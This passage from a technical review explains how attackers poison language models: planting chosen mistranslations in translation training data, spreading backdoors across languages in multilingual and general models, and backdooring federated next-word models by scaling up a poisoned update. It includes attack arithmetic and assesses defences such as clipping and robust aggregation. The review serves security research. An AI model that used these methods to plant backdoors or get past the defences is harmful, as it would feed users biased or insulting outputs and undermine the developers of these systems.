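In the plain attack, the attacker inserts the toxin into English sentences about the target without checking how they translate. In the filtered attack, the attacker runs the altered sentences through an English–German translator and keeps those whose German version has lost the toxin but still has the target's name. Few sentences pass this filter, so the attacker uses a language model to write more sentences around the fragments that passed.

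Wang and colleagues trained the final system on about 200,000 human-made sentence pairs from transcribed talks and 200,000 English news sentences, plus 1,024 poisoned ones. For each target, they then translated between 88 and 1,606 German sentences that mentioned it and counted the outputs that contained the toxin.

| Target and toxin | Clean uses of the target | Clean uses of the toxin | Plain poison whose toxin was dropped | Success, plain | Success, filtered | BLEU, plain | BLEU, filtered |
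|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, "dopey" | 21 | 1 | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% | 23.3 | 23.7 |
| Van Gogh, "madman" | 14 | 6 | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Cigarette, "wholesome" | 77 | 4 | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 22.7 | 23.2 |
| Earth, "flat" | 342 | 293 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% | 23.4 | 23.0 |

The plain attack worked better than dropped words alone would predict. Only about 17 of the 1,024 cigarette sentences had lost "wholesome" in German, yet the word appeared in more than half of the translations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the system predicting each English word from both the German sentence and the English it has written so far. The plain poison teaches it that "wholesome" often appears beside "cigarette", whatever the German sentence contains. Toxins placed after the name worked better than toxins placed before it, which fits this explanation because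 a toxin after the name always follows the same English words.

The filter made almost no difference for Van Gogh and cigarettes, but the result for Einstein was 18 points worse with it. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of 139 test sentences, and the paper gives no reason for it. One possible reason is that the filtered sentences were less varied, because a language model had built many of them from the same few fragments.

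The researchers also tried 12 toxins on Einstein, with 128 poisoned sentences each, and "dopey" had the lowest success rate. Both praise, such as "noble", and abuse, such as "vile", appeared throughout the ranking. Toxins that the reverse system dropped more often tended to succeed more often. With 64 poisoned sentences, the plain attack succeeded less than 10% of the time on all four targets.

### Why "flat earth" resists

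Both "earth" and "flat" are common in the clean data, so the poison collides with clean examples, as Xu and colleagues had described for paired sentences. The 342 uses of "earth" mostly appear without "flat", and the 293 uses of "flat" show that the word belongs in a translation when the German has a word for it. The plain poison hardly changes this pattern, because in nearly all of its pairs the German sentence also says that the earth is flat. "Wholesome" has only four clean uses, so the system has had little chance to learn which German word it translates and may simply learn it as part of a phrase about cigarettes.

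After filtering, all 1,024 German sentences mention the earth without calling it flat, while their English counterparts do. These pairs outnumber the clean uses of "earth" by three to one, but the attack succeeded only 40.1% of the time. Some of these successes, like some of the 2.6% for the plain attack, may have come from German input that really did mention a flat earth, since any output containing the word "flat" counted as a success.

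Only about 2% of the altered "earth" sentences passed the filter, so an attacker would need roughly 50,000 of them to end up with 1,024. Selecting sentences this way brought the success rate to 43% without a language model. Using a language model reduced the number of starting sentences needed and left the success rate about the same.

### Five million pairs and a costly defence

The larger experiment used five million human-translated sentence pairs and five million English news sentences, with "dopey Albert Einstein" as the planted phrase. Einstein's name occurred 724 times in the clean data and "dopey" 159 times. With 1,024 poisoned sentences, the plain attack succeeded 0.7% of the time. The filtered attack began to have a noticeable effect with 256 poisoned sentences. BLEU was 33.5 for the poisoned system and 33.1 for the clean one.

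The 0.02% poisoning rate in the paper's abstract is 1,024 of the five million English sentences. As a share of all the training data, the rate is about 0.01%.

The attacker doesn't need the developer's own reverse system. Sentences selected with Google Translate worked nearly as well as those selected with the developer's system, but those selected with a weak system trained only on the talks worked less well.

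Wang and colleagues also examined the poisoned systems' *attention*, the weights that show how much each German word contributes to each English one. When the poison was a small part of the training data, "dopey" drew mostly on the German name, as if it were part of the name's translation. When the poison was a large part, the system began the phrase and then drew on punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker, which suggests it was producing the phrase from memory.

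Their defence repeats the trusted human pairs during training so that the web text counts for less. In the small experiment, this weakened the attack but lowered BLEU by more than two points. In the large one, counting the human pairs eight times cut the plain attack to zero but left the filtered attack at 43%. Much of the BLEU loss in the small experiment arose because the human pairs were talks, while the English text and the test sentences were news. A developer whose trusted pairs resemble the material to be translated would probably lose less.

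The researchers expected fine-tuning on clean data, which had worked for Xu and colleagues, to be a better compromise but didn't try it. They doubted that grammar or sentiment checks could find the poison without many false alarms, unless the developer already knew the target. The filter that Wang, He and colleagues built in 2022 might do better, since a dropped toxin has no match in the German sentence.

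Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite this experiment as an example of word replacement, but "dopey Albert Einstein", like "illegal immigrants", adds a fixed word without replacing any. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether such outputs are mistranslations, calling them "incorrect and malicious" in one place and "not errors" in another.

### Poison in Malay–Javanese that reaches Indonesian–English

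A single translation model can also cover many languages. The developer pools sentence pairs from all of them, tags each sentence with its language, and trains one set of weights with one shared vocabulary. Languages with little training text benefit from what the model learns in the others. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoning also carry over between languages.

Their collection held nearly 99 million pairs among English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. More than half were Indonesian–English, and only about 430,000 were Malay–Javanese. They put the poison in the Malay–Javanese pairs and tested Indonesian–English translation, with eight planted mistranslations in each model. One turned "Ford" into "Tesla", and another put "Dopey" before "Einstein". For each mistranslation, they translated 100 Wikipedia sentences that contained the trigger.

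The attack used three methods to make poisoned sentence pairs. The first inserted the trigger and the toxin into random pairs, without regard for grammar. The second took pairs that already contained the trigger and changed only the trigger's translation. The third took Indonesian sentences with English mistranslations and labelled them as Malay–Javanese. The table gives the results for models trained from scratch with 1,024 poisoned pairs.

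| How the poison was made | Success, Malay–Javanese | Success, Indonesian–English | Poison left after a language check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and toxin inserted at random | 17.7% | 13.8% | 76.1% |
| Translation of the trigger changed | 39.8% | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Indonesian–English pairs filed as Malay–Javanese | 27.4% | 19.9% | 50.7% |

The success rate of about 20% highlighted in the abstract comes from the last row. The paper describes this as a case in which neither language of the attacked pair was poisoned, but the poison in that row consists of Indonesian and English sentences with the wrong labels, so it is close to ordinary paired poisoning. It was also the easiest kind to notice, because it cut BLEU for Malay–Javanese from 16.0 to 11.2. When the poison was actually in other languages, the success rate was 13% to 14%. BLEU for Indonesian–English stayed within 0.2 points of the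 clean model's 33.7 in all three cases.

The abstract also gives the poisoning budget as less than 0.01% of the data. A total of 1,024 pairs would be about 0.001%, so the 1,024 figure is probably for each of the eight mistranslations.

The language check in the last column scores how clearly each sentence belongs to its labelled language, and the researchers discarded the worst-scoring 20% of the data. A second check, which scores how well the two sentences in a pair match in meaning, was a weaker defence. After the researchers removed the 20% that scored worst on it, more than 90% of every kind of poison remained, a higher share than of the genuine pairs. Genuine Malay–Javanese data is so noisy that crude poison scores well by comparison. The researchers rarely saw this problem with Indonesian–English pairs.

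### A trigger tied to its spelling

Malay and Indonesian are closely related and spell many words the same way, such as *teh* (tea). Wang and colleagues think that, with enough poison, the model learns to translate a string of letters the same way regardless of the language tag or context, so the mistranslation appears wherever that string does.

An experiment with Tamil, which has its own script, supports this. The researchers planted mistranslations of Tamil words in the Tamil–Javanese pairs. The attack succeeded almost 90% of the time on that pair and about 62% of the time when the model translated Tamil into English or Indonesian. The success rate was zero when it translated English into Indonesian, because Einstein's name in Latin letters is a different string from its Tamil spelling.

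Clean examples again weakened the attack. In a larger test with 4,096 poisoned pairs, the Indonesian–English success rate was 32.0% for Indonesian nouns that don't exist in Malay and 19.3% for nouns the two languages share, because shared words have more correct translations elsewhere in the data. Numbers were hardest to change, with 3.0% success when the attack altered a digit and 0.3% when it lengthened the number, because the model usually copies digits. The few successes could still mislead, as when a sentence about three deaths among 307 passengers came out with 300 passengers.

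Adding more poison raised the success rate for Malay–Javanese but barely changed it for Indonesian–English, so an attacker who wants to reach the larger language can't simply publish more poisoned text.

The planted words also appeared regardless of context. One Indonesian test sentence tells how a slingshot finally brought down Goliath, but in the poisoned model's translation, snowfall brought him down. An English reader would see that something was wrong there, but "Tesla" in place of "Ford" would be harder to spot.

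The paper simulates a low-resource language pair with 430,000 sentence pairs, which is more than many real pairs have. In large multilingual translators, which cover a hundred languages or more, the poison might spread further or be diluted by the clean data.

### Translation by general language models

The 2024 experiments used dedicated translation systems. The researchers said they left out models that only continue text, as chatbots do, because such models were then worse translators, especially for languages with little text, and cost more to train. People now use chatbots to translate, but no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted a chosen mistranslation, such as turning "help refugees" into "stop refugees", in a general language model. The nearest experiments test whether other backdoors carry over from one language to another.

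He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, fine-tuned BLOOM, an open 7.1-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 instructions in each of 12 languages. In one test, they poisoned a fifth of the instructions in Portuguese and in Vietnamese so that a trigger sentence made the model reply with a fixed statement of hatred. They then translated the trigger into each of the other languages. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on average and more than 98% of the time in several languages, including English, Russian and Chinese. In GPT-4o, the average success rate over 26 languages was 99%.

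The Tamil trigger did not work outside its own script, but this one, written in the Latin alphabet, still worked when translated into Russian and Chinese. BLOOM seems to have learned the trigger's meaning. If general models do the same with a planted mistranslation, poison in one language could affect translation from many others. A mistranslation may transfer less well, though, because it has to fit the target language, whereas the hateful English sentence was the same every time. When He and colleagues planted refusals instead, refusals in the user's own language transferred less well than refusals in English.

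Later results are mixed. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, planted a false label in models that rate how toxic a text is, using a rare string as the trigger in six languages. They report average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya, and describe these as transfer between languages, but the averages include results in the poisoned language itself. Without those results, the averages fall to about 66%, 11% and 1%, so the backdoor transferred readily to other languages in Gemma and hardly at all in Aya. They leave translation to future work.

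*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also repeats some earlier attacks, found no transfer between English and Chinese in either direction. The experiment replaced 200 of 2,000 training samples in the poisoned language, and rewriting the poison to sound more natural didn't help. He et al. had used 1,000 poisoned samples per language, which may account for part of the difference in results.

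In other recent work, the trigger or the planted behaviour is the choice of language. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadLingual*, trained models to give a fixed, insulting answer to anyone who wrote in a chosen language, such as German. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English–French models, planted harmless triggers in the pre-training data that make the models switch from English to French or German, so that other researchers could study them. To teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German, Souly and colleagues had the model translate the correct English answers for the poisoned examples. These answers are still correct, and a user who expected English would notice the switch at once.

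General-purpose models can also mistranslate without poisoned training data. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Cracks*, studied translation models that look up related text before they translate an idiom. When the retrieved text was misleading, the models attended less to the idiom and more to that text, and they became more confident as their accuracy fell. Fine-tuning made them more robust, but less accurate when the retrieved text was good. An attacker who could alter the reference material might exploit this weakness without access to the training data, though the study tested noisy text, not a planted attack.

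Planting mistranslations may be easier in some ways and harder in others in a general model than in a translation system. A general model trains directly on English web text, with no reverse system to translate an insult back into German. Pages that insult Einstein would make the insult more likely after his name, but probably in essays and answers as well as in translations, so the backdoor would be easier to notice. The model also reads far more clean text about any well-known name than a translation system does. Obscure names and small languages are less protected because there is less clean text about them or in them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that an attacker could more easily poison much of the available text in a small language, which would put developers of non-English models at particular risk.

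## A single participant who replaces a federated next-word model

A participant in federated learning does part of the training on their own device and sends the result to the server. Unlike someone who plants mistranslations on the web, they don't need a crawler to collect their page or a filter to keep it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one participant, selected for one round of training, could make a next-word model finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word.

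The success rates come from a small, older model. The arithmetic of the attack remains relevant because averaging is still the usual way to combine updates. That arithmetic also explains why altering the weights worked so much better than altering the training text.

### How the server combines the updates

Federated training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server picks $m$ of the $n$ participants at random and sends them the current shared model, $G^t$. Participant $i$ trains it on local text, which produces a local model $L_i^{t+1}$, and sends back the difference between the two. The server then applies this rule:

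$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

$G$ and $L_i$ each stand for millions of weights, and the server applies the rule to every weight separately. The global learning rate $\eta$ controls how far the shared model moves in one round. If $\eta$ equals $n/m$, the factor in front of the sum is $1/m$ and the new shared model is the plain average of the local models. With a smaller $\eta$, the server keeps part of the old model.

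Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 83,293 participants, with 100 per round, and set $\eta$ to 800, so $\eta/n$ is about 0.0096. If all 100 participants made the same change, the shared model would move 96% of the way to it. A single participant's change moves the model slightly less than 1% of the way.

### Why one poisoned update disappears

Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the shared model and has to be 2.5 for the backdoor to work. To keep the numbers simple, round the factor to 0.01. The 99 honest updates move the weight up or down by small amounts, and these changes add up to 0.3. An attacker who trains on poisoned text and honestly submits the result, 2.5, gets this:

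$$2.0 + 0.01 \times (0.5 + 0.3) = 2.008$$

The weight has barely moved, and the next rounds of honest training will probably erase the change. An attacker who does only this must be selected often, and even then the backdoor builds up slowly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this attack, which is ordinary data poisoning, as their baseline.

The stronger attack, *model replacement*, starts from the model the attacker wants everyone to have, called $X$. The attacker makes $X$ by training the current shared model on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned text, so that it does its normal job and contains the backdoor. The remaining problem is what to submit so that the server's average comes out as $X$. Setting $G^{t+1}$ to $X$ and writing the attacker's submission $\tilde{L}_m^{t+1}$ separately from the honest ones gives

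$$X = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right) + \frac{\eta}{n}\left(\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

and solving for the submission gives

$$\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} = \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right) \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t$$

The attacker can't know the sum of the honest changes, so they leave it out. This is a reasonable approximation late in training, when the shared model has already learned what most people's text has in common. The remaining changes reflect individual habits and mostly cancel out.

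The attacker therefore multiplies the poisoned change by $n/\eta$, which is 83,293/800, or about 104. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rounded it to 100. In the example, the attacker now submits 2.0 + 100 × 0.5 = 52, and the server computes

$$2.0 + 0.01 \times (50 + 0.3) = 2.503$$

The server divides by about as much as the attacker multiplied, so the weight ends up where the attacker wanted it.

### Waiting for the right round

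The approximation fails early in training, when honest participants are all learning the same common words and their updates are similar. If the 99 honest updates each raised the example weight by 0.2, they would add up to 19.8, and the weight would end at 2.698 instead of 2.5. More rounds like that would push it further away. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same backdoor at different points in training and found that the early ones quickly disappeared, while those planted after about 1,000 rounds tended to stay.

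Participants can't choose when the server selects them. The server picks 100 of 83,293 participants each round, so a given phone takes part about once in 833 rounds. An attacker with a single phone could behave honestly in the early rounds, but would then have to wait to be selected again. The single-round result assumes that the attacker is selected at a good time.

The attacker may also not know $n$ or $\eta$, but this mattered little. Backdoor accuracy, the paper's name for attack success rate, was still high when the multiplier was well below 100, and a multiplier above 100 didn't ruin the shared model.

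### "Pasta from Astoria is"

The test model was a two-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The test model is a causal language model by the definition used for the larger models, though it only had to suggest the next word, not write whole passages.

The training text was Reddit posts from November 2017. Each user with between 150 and 500 posts that month represented one phone, which gave 83,293 participants with an average of 247 posts each. The vocabulary was the 50,000 most frequent words. The researchers tested ordinary prediction on 5,034 posts from October 2017.

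The attacker wanted the model to suggest a particular word when a user typed the beginning of a particular sentence, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried ten such natural triggers and averaged the results.

Besides the false text, the attacker's training differed from normal training in one way. It counted the penalty for only the last word of the planted sentence, rather than for every word in a post, so it trained the model to predict "delicious" but not to write "pasta from Astoria".

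When the server selected the attacker for a single round, the shared model's backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually. The backdoor lasted for almost 100 rounds. The baseline attack, also submitted once, failed to plant a backdoor.

A single update could plant several backdoors at once. When the attacker trained in all ten sentences together, the shared model suggested the planted word at least 90% of the time for each sentence right after the attack, and its accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one percentage point. That accuracy was only about 19% before the attack, because many different words can follow the beginning of most sentences.

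The near-perfect rate measures only how often the planted word follows the planted sentence. It doesn't show whether "pasta from Brooklyn is" also makes the model predict "delicious", which Souly and colleagues would have tested as near-trigger accuracy. It also can't be compared with the model's 19% accuracy on ordinary text, because the attacker chose a single right answer for the planted sentence.

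### Eight phones against four hundred, or two thousand

An attacker who controls several phones can plant the backdoor again whenever the server picks one of them. With 0.1% of the participants, about 83 phones, the attacker took part in one round out of ten on average, and backdoor accuracy stayed close to 100%. With 0.01%, about eight phones, backdoor accuracy averaged 50% over 100 rounds.

The 50% average most likely mixes rounds in which the model had the backdoor with rounds in which it had not yet received it or had largely lost it, rather than showing a backdoor that works half the time. The server picks any of the eight phones about once in 104 rounds, and in more than a third of all stretches of 100 rounds it picks none of them. Whether the backdoor worked for a user would depend on which round's model was on the phone.

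Data poisoning needed many more phones to reach the same 50%, though how many is unclear because the paper's figures differ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give 4,000 participants in the first version, from 2018. In the latest preprint, they give 400 in the introduction and 2.5% of participants in the results, which would be about 2,000. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, they give no number and say only that model replacement greatly outperforms data poisoning.

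The 2.5% is most likely to be right, since it appears next to the measurements. The 400 could be the old 4,000 with a zero missing. Under the three figures, model replacement needs 50, 250 or 500 times fewer phones respectively, so the conclusion holds whichever is right. Anyone who quotes the ratio should still say which figure it comes from.

With 2,000 phones, two or three poisoned updates enter each round on average. Each has less than 1% of the weight, but they all push the model in the same direction while the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the poisoned updates' effect accumulates. In the 2018 version, the baseline's backdoor accuracy rose gradually and never reached full success.

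Model replacement had a smaller advantage in a test on images, where the attacker wanted the model to label cars of a certain colour as birds. The test had 100 participants, with ten in each round, so each update made up a tenth of the average. Model replacement with 1% of the participants worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. Averaging dilutes a poisoned update more when more participants share the round, so scaling up the update helps the attacker more in a larger system.

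### Why a rare sentence lasts

After the attack, honest participants keep training the shared model on their own text. This changes the weights that hold the backdoor and unintentionally removes it.

The backdoor fades faster when honest participants' data more often changes the weights it depends on. In the image test, honest participants had correctly labeled photographs of the cars the backdoor targeted, and the model unlearned it relatively fast. The word backdoor lasted longer. Few Reddit users write about pasta from Astoria, so few honest updates contradict "delicious" after that phrase, and the weights stay close to where the attacker put them. Xu and colleagues called the same competition in translation data a collision, but here the correct examples arrive after the poison.

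Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured how large a change the attacker needs for different words. Their reasoning follows Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of the planted word $y$ after the trigger $x$ to how common each is:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\, P(y)}{P(x)}$$

A common planted word makes the right side larger and a common trigger makes it smaller, so the attacker needs to change the model less when the trigger is rare and the planted word is common. To test this, the experiment varied only the last word of the trigger ("pasta from Astoria is", "looks" or "tastes") and the planted word. The size of a change to the model is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its weights.

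| Last word of the trigger | Times it occurs in the Reddit data | Planted word | Times it occurs | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 8.6 million | palatable | 1,000 | 89.5 |
| is | 8.6 million | delicious | 11,000 | 53.3 |
| is | 8.6 million | amazing | 1.1 million | 37.3 |
| looks | 250,000 | delicious | 11,000 | 45.7 |
| tastes | 11,000 | delicious | 11,000 | 26.7 |

The pattern matches the prediction in both directions. The attacker needs half the change with "tastes" instead of "is", and well under half with "amazing" instead of "palatable".

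Rarity may not be the whole reason, though. People often write that something tastes delicious, so a clean model has probably learned the pairing already, and the attacker only has to strengthen it. The five rows also come from one sentence about pasta. And the table shows how hard a backdoor is to plant, not how long it lasts. The evidence on duration comes from the comparison with the car images and the explanation about rarely updated weights. That explanation is plausible, but the word model and the image model differ in much more than the rarity of the trigger.

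### What the server can't see

If the server saw individual submissions, it could probably easily spot one that contains 52 where the others contain about 2, but in many federated systems it doesn't see them. An update can reveal a good deal about the text behind it, so phones use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

In one common design, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two phones have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on 40, they send 43 and −35. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct total, but can't work out either phone's update.

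The protocol hides the attacker's update just as it hides everyone else's. The server in the example receives only the total change to the weight, 50.3. It might detect that the shared model has moved unusually far, but it can't determine that one phone contributed 50 of the total. It could discard the whole round, including the work of 99 honest participants, but the attacker could try again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described adding a check for odd updates without breaking the protocol's privacy as a difficult open problem.

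They doubted that filtering out unusual updates would help much. People write about different things in different ways, so honest updates already differ widely, and a filter strict enough to catch attackers would also discard updates from many honest but unusual users. They also trained poisoned updates to look normal, and the detection methods they tried then did little to stop the backdoor.

A server can also change how it combines updates, without judging who is honest. Taking the median of the submissions for each weight would discard the 52. But the median also discards submissions from honest participants whose text is unlike the majority's, and federated learning is supposed to include their data. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their Reddit model this way with no attacker, accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2%. Another rule, Krum, picks the one submission closest to its neighbours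 and makes it the next shared model. Krum made the attack easier, because a poisoned model that gets picked becomes the shared model without any scaling.

*Clipping*, which shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length, was more effective because the one-participant attack relies on sending an update about a hundred times too long. Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined clipping with random noise, as in methods that protect users' privacy, and raised the number of participants per round to 1,000. The attack still worked on some sentences when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000. In one of these tests, the changes for five of the ten sentences exceeded the limit. Limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack also seriously harmed ordinary prediction.

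The paper presents this as a sign that the defence's drawbacks are too great. It also suggests how much the well-known result depends on a server that accepts updates of any size, since the attack otherwise needs 50 attackers in one round instead of one. Other researchers have since questioned how realistic such attacks are, and *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that runs many of them under the same conditions, found that popular attacks and defences both did worse than earlier papers had claimed.

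### Whether one word changes an opinion

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that many people trust recommendations from machines, so even one suggested word "may change some user's opinion about an event, person, or brand."

The experiment measures only whether the model suggests "delicious". No user saw the suggestion, so the experiment doesn't test whether biased suggestions shift people's views. A person would have to notice the suggestion, accept it and then think better of Astoria's restaurants because they had accepted it, and the paper has no data on any of these steps. The two studies it cites in support of such an effect are about trust in recommendations and the spread of emotion through a social network, and neither situation is much like a keyboard suggesting one word. Testing the effect requires experiments on people, which other researchers have since run with writing assistants.

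The paper's explanation of why backdoors last also counts against the remark. A backdoor lasts because very few people type the trigger, so very few people see the suggestion. Those who do are already writing about pasta from Astoria and probably have an opinion of it. A propagandist would prefer a trigger that millions of people type, such as a famous politician's name followed by "is". But those people would also type their own endings, and their phones would train the model on those endings. The attacker could compensate by controlling more phones and planting the word repeatedly. A new name would be a better trigger, at least until people started writing about it.

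Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2021 description of earlier backdoors covers their own work here, since they are two of this paper's five authors. The description fits this attack better than it fits the code completer or the iPhone experiment. The attacker fixes the output in advance, one word for each sentence. The word expresses a judgement but is chosen without regard to the wider text, like "cheap" in front of "immigrants" in Xu and colleagues' translations. "Delicious" suits the sentence before it only because the attacker wrote that sentence too. An attacker who wanted the model to produce praise for Astoria's restaurants in general would have to think of every way a user might mention them and plant a word after each one.

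## How long federated backdoors last and how realistic they are

The one-phone attack of 2018 works only if the server accepts an update about a hundred times larger than normal and happens to pick the attacker's phone late in training. The model also gradually stops producing the planted word once the attacker stops taking part. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers argued about whether a deployed system would meet these conditions. They used small models, so their success rates are now of historical interest, but the question of what access an attacker would have applies to any model trained with federated learning.

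### A limit on the length of an update

Most of the researchers behind the first reply worked at Google, which trains its phone keyboard with federated learning. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping, in which the server sets a maximum length $M$ and shortens any longer update:

$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta \rVert / M)}$$

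Here $\Delta$ is one participant's update and $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is its length. If $M$ is 3, the server leaves an update of length 2 unchanged and scales an update of length 60 down to 3. With 30 equally weighted participants, a single attacker can move the shared model by at most 0.1 in a round.

Sun and colleagues tested a limit on the length of each participant's update, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even though an attacker took part in every round and knew the limit. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack, but adding a little random noise to the weights weakened it. Even without a limit, the attack was weaker when the attacker controlled less than 1% of the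 participants.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that update-size limits and noise strong enough to stop their word backdoors also ruined ordinary prediction. The digit test was easier to defend because honest participants held correctly labelled 7s, so their training repaired the model. Ordinary training is less likely to remove a word backdoor such as "pasta from Astoria is delicious", because almost nobody types a sentence that corrects it.

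Later tests on text support the less optimistic result. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, planted three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. Clipping reduced backdoor accuracy only to 60–70%. Having each participant add noise to the update before sending it reduced backdoor accuracy to 43–55%, but in another of their tests this kind of noise reduced ordinary accuracy much more than clipping did. Zhang, Su and Sun (2022) also found text backdoors harder to defend against than image backdoors. They attribute this to the backdoor's small relative strength in a poisoned text update, which makes the update hard to tell from an honest one.

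Clipping also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server can't shorten an update it can't see, and an attacker won't shorten their own. Sun and colleagues suggest a *range proof*, a cryptographic guarantee that a hidden number lies within a limit. In 2019, researchers were still looking for a version efficient enough for phones.

### Sentences that almost nobody types

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) answered yes to Sun's question in *Attack of the Tails*. They used *edge cases*, inputs that are unlikely but possible in ordinary data, so that few honest participants would hold examples to correct the model. They taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, a sentiment classifier to label praise for the Greek director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, and a next-word model to finish sentences about Athens with negative words.

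Wang and colleagues report that attackers needed to control 0.5% to 1% of the participants across their five tasks. Attackers who controlled their own training could keep every update within the server's limit and got past all five defences tested, including clipping, weak noise and Krum. Attackers who could change only their data usually failed against Krum but succeeded against clipping. These defence tests covered images and sentiment classification, not the next-word model, so they don't show whether the Athens backdoor would have survived.

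The attack weakened in all five tasks when honest participants also held the rare examples with correct labels. It was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of those examples.

Filters that block an attacker can also exclude honest participants with similar data. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave photographs of Southwest planes to ten honest participants as well as to the attacker. Krum, which keeps only the submission closest to its neighbours, never chose any of the eleven. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had expected such filters to have this side effect.

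Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that limits on update length can't rule out backdoors. Suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. If the second number is 0 in every ordinary input and 1 in a rare one, an attacker can give the rare input any score by changing the second weight, without affecting any ordinary score. Their theorem extends this to neural networks. If a small change to an input can flip the model's answer, a small change to the weights can flip it too, without changing the answers on the other examples.

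The proof assumes the network's internal representations of all the examples are linearly independent, which is possible only in a layer with at least as many units as there are examples. A keyboard model trained on millions of posts is far narrower than that. We can therefore conclude little about phones from the theorem, though the experiments suggest that large networks have enough spare capacity for a backdoor anyway. A second result, that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, applies to the worst case, so particular backdoors may still be easy to find.

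The researchers don't expect edge-case backdoors to affect many users, but they do expect the failures to fall on small groups, such as people in ethnic dress whom an image classifier mislabels.

### Weights that nobody else changes

Backdoors with common triggers would reach more people, but honest participants constantly retrain the weights that hold them. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) made these backdoors last longer by planting them in weights that honest participants change less. Honest updates in each round mostly change a small share of the model's weights, and participants can see which ones by comparing the shared model before and after the round. The attacker uses only the remaining weights, where honest updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

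To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's *lifespan* as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves before backdoor accuracy falls below 50%. Their backdoors made a next-word model trained on Reddit complete common phrases about groups of people with insults. The server clipped updates in every test.

| Trigger | Participants per round | Rounds attacked | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
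|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words | 10 | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two words | 10 | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One word | 10 | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Three words | 100 | 150 | 56 | 154 |

The gain was largest for the one-word trigger. After the trigger, the model suggests an insulting sentence one word at a time, so the attack works only if the user accepts several suggestions in a row. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether users would do this.

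Noise reduced Neurotoxin's advantage without removing it. In a test with a shorter attack, a small amount of noise cut the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. Neurotoxin uses weights that are normally disturbed very little, so the same noise affects them more.

*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) uses rare tokens as triggers and alters only their embeddings. An *embedding* is the list of numbers a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary. If a token never occurs in honest participants' text, their training hardly changes its embedding, which protects the attacker's changes. Because the rest of the model keeps changing, Yoo and Kwak also trained the trigger on several past copies of the shared model so that it would work with later ones.

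The backdoor attack was tested on DistilBERT, a small pre-trained model, with two classification tasks. When 1% of participants were attackers, the trigger made the model assign 87% to 98% of newsgroup posts to the attacker's chosen topic, depending on how unevenly the topics were spread among participants. With 0.5% attackers, it flipped the model's classification of 98% to 99% of film-review sentences, and with 0.1% it still flipped more than 90%. Clipping, noise and checks on each submission's accuracy weakened the backdoor but did not reliably remove it.

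The simulated system had only 100 participants, so an attacker share of 0.1% would be a tenth of a participant. Yoo and Kwak represented that share as one attacker who appears once every 100 rounds, among the ten participants the server picks each round. In the attacked round, the attacker has a tenth of the vote.

The trigger is also artificial, so someone has to put it into the input. An attacker could plausibly do this to a news recommender by uploading articles that contain the token, but not to a private message on someone else's phone. Next-word models would also be less convenient targets because many of them use the same embedding table to read words and to predict them. Each training prediction slightly lowers the scores of all the words that did not come next, so training by honest clients would slightly change a rare token's embedding even if nobody typed it.

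### How many phones an attacker could control

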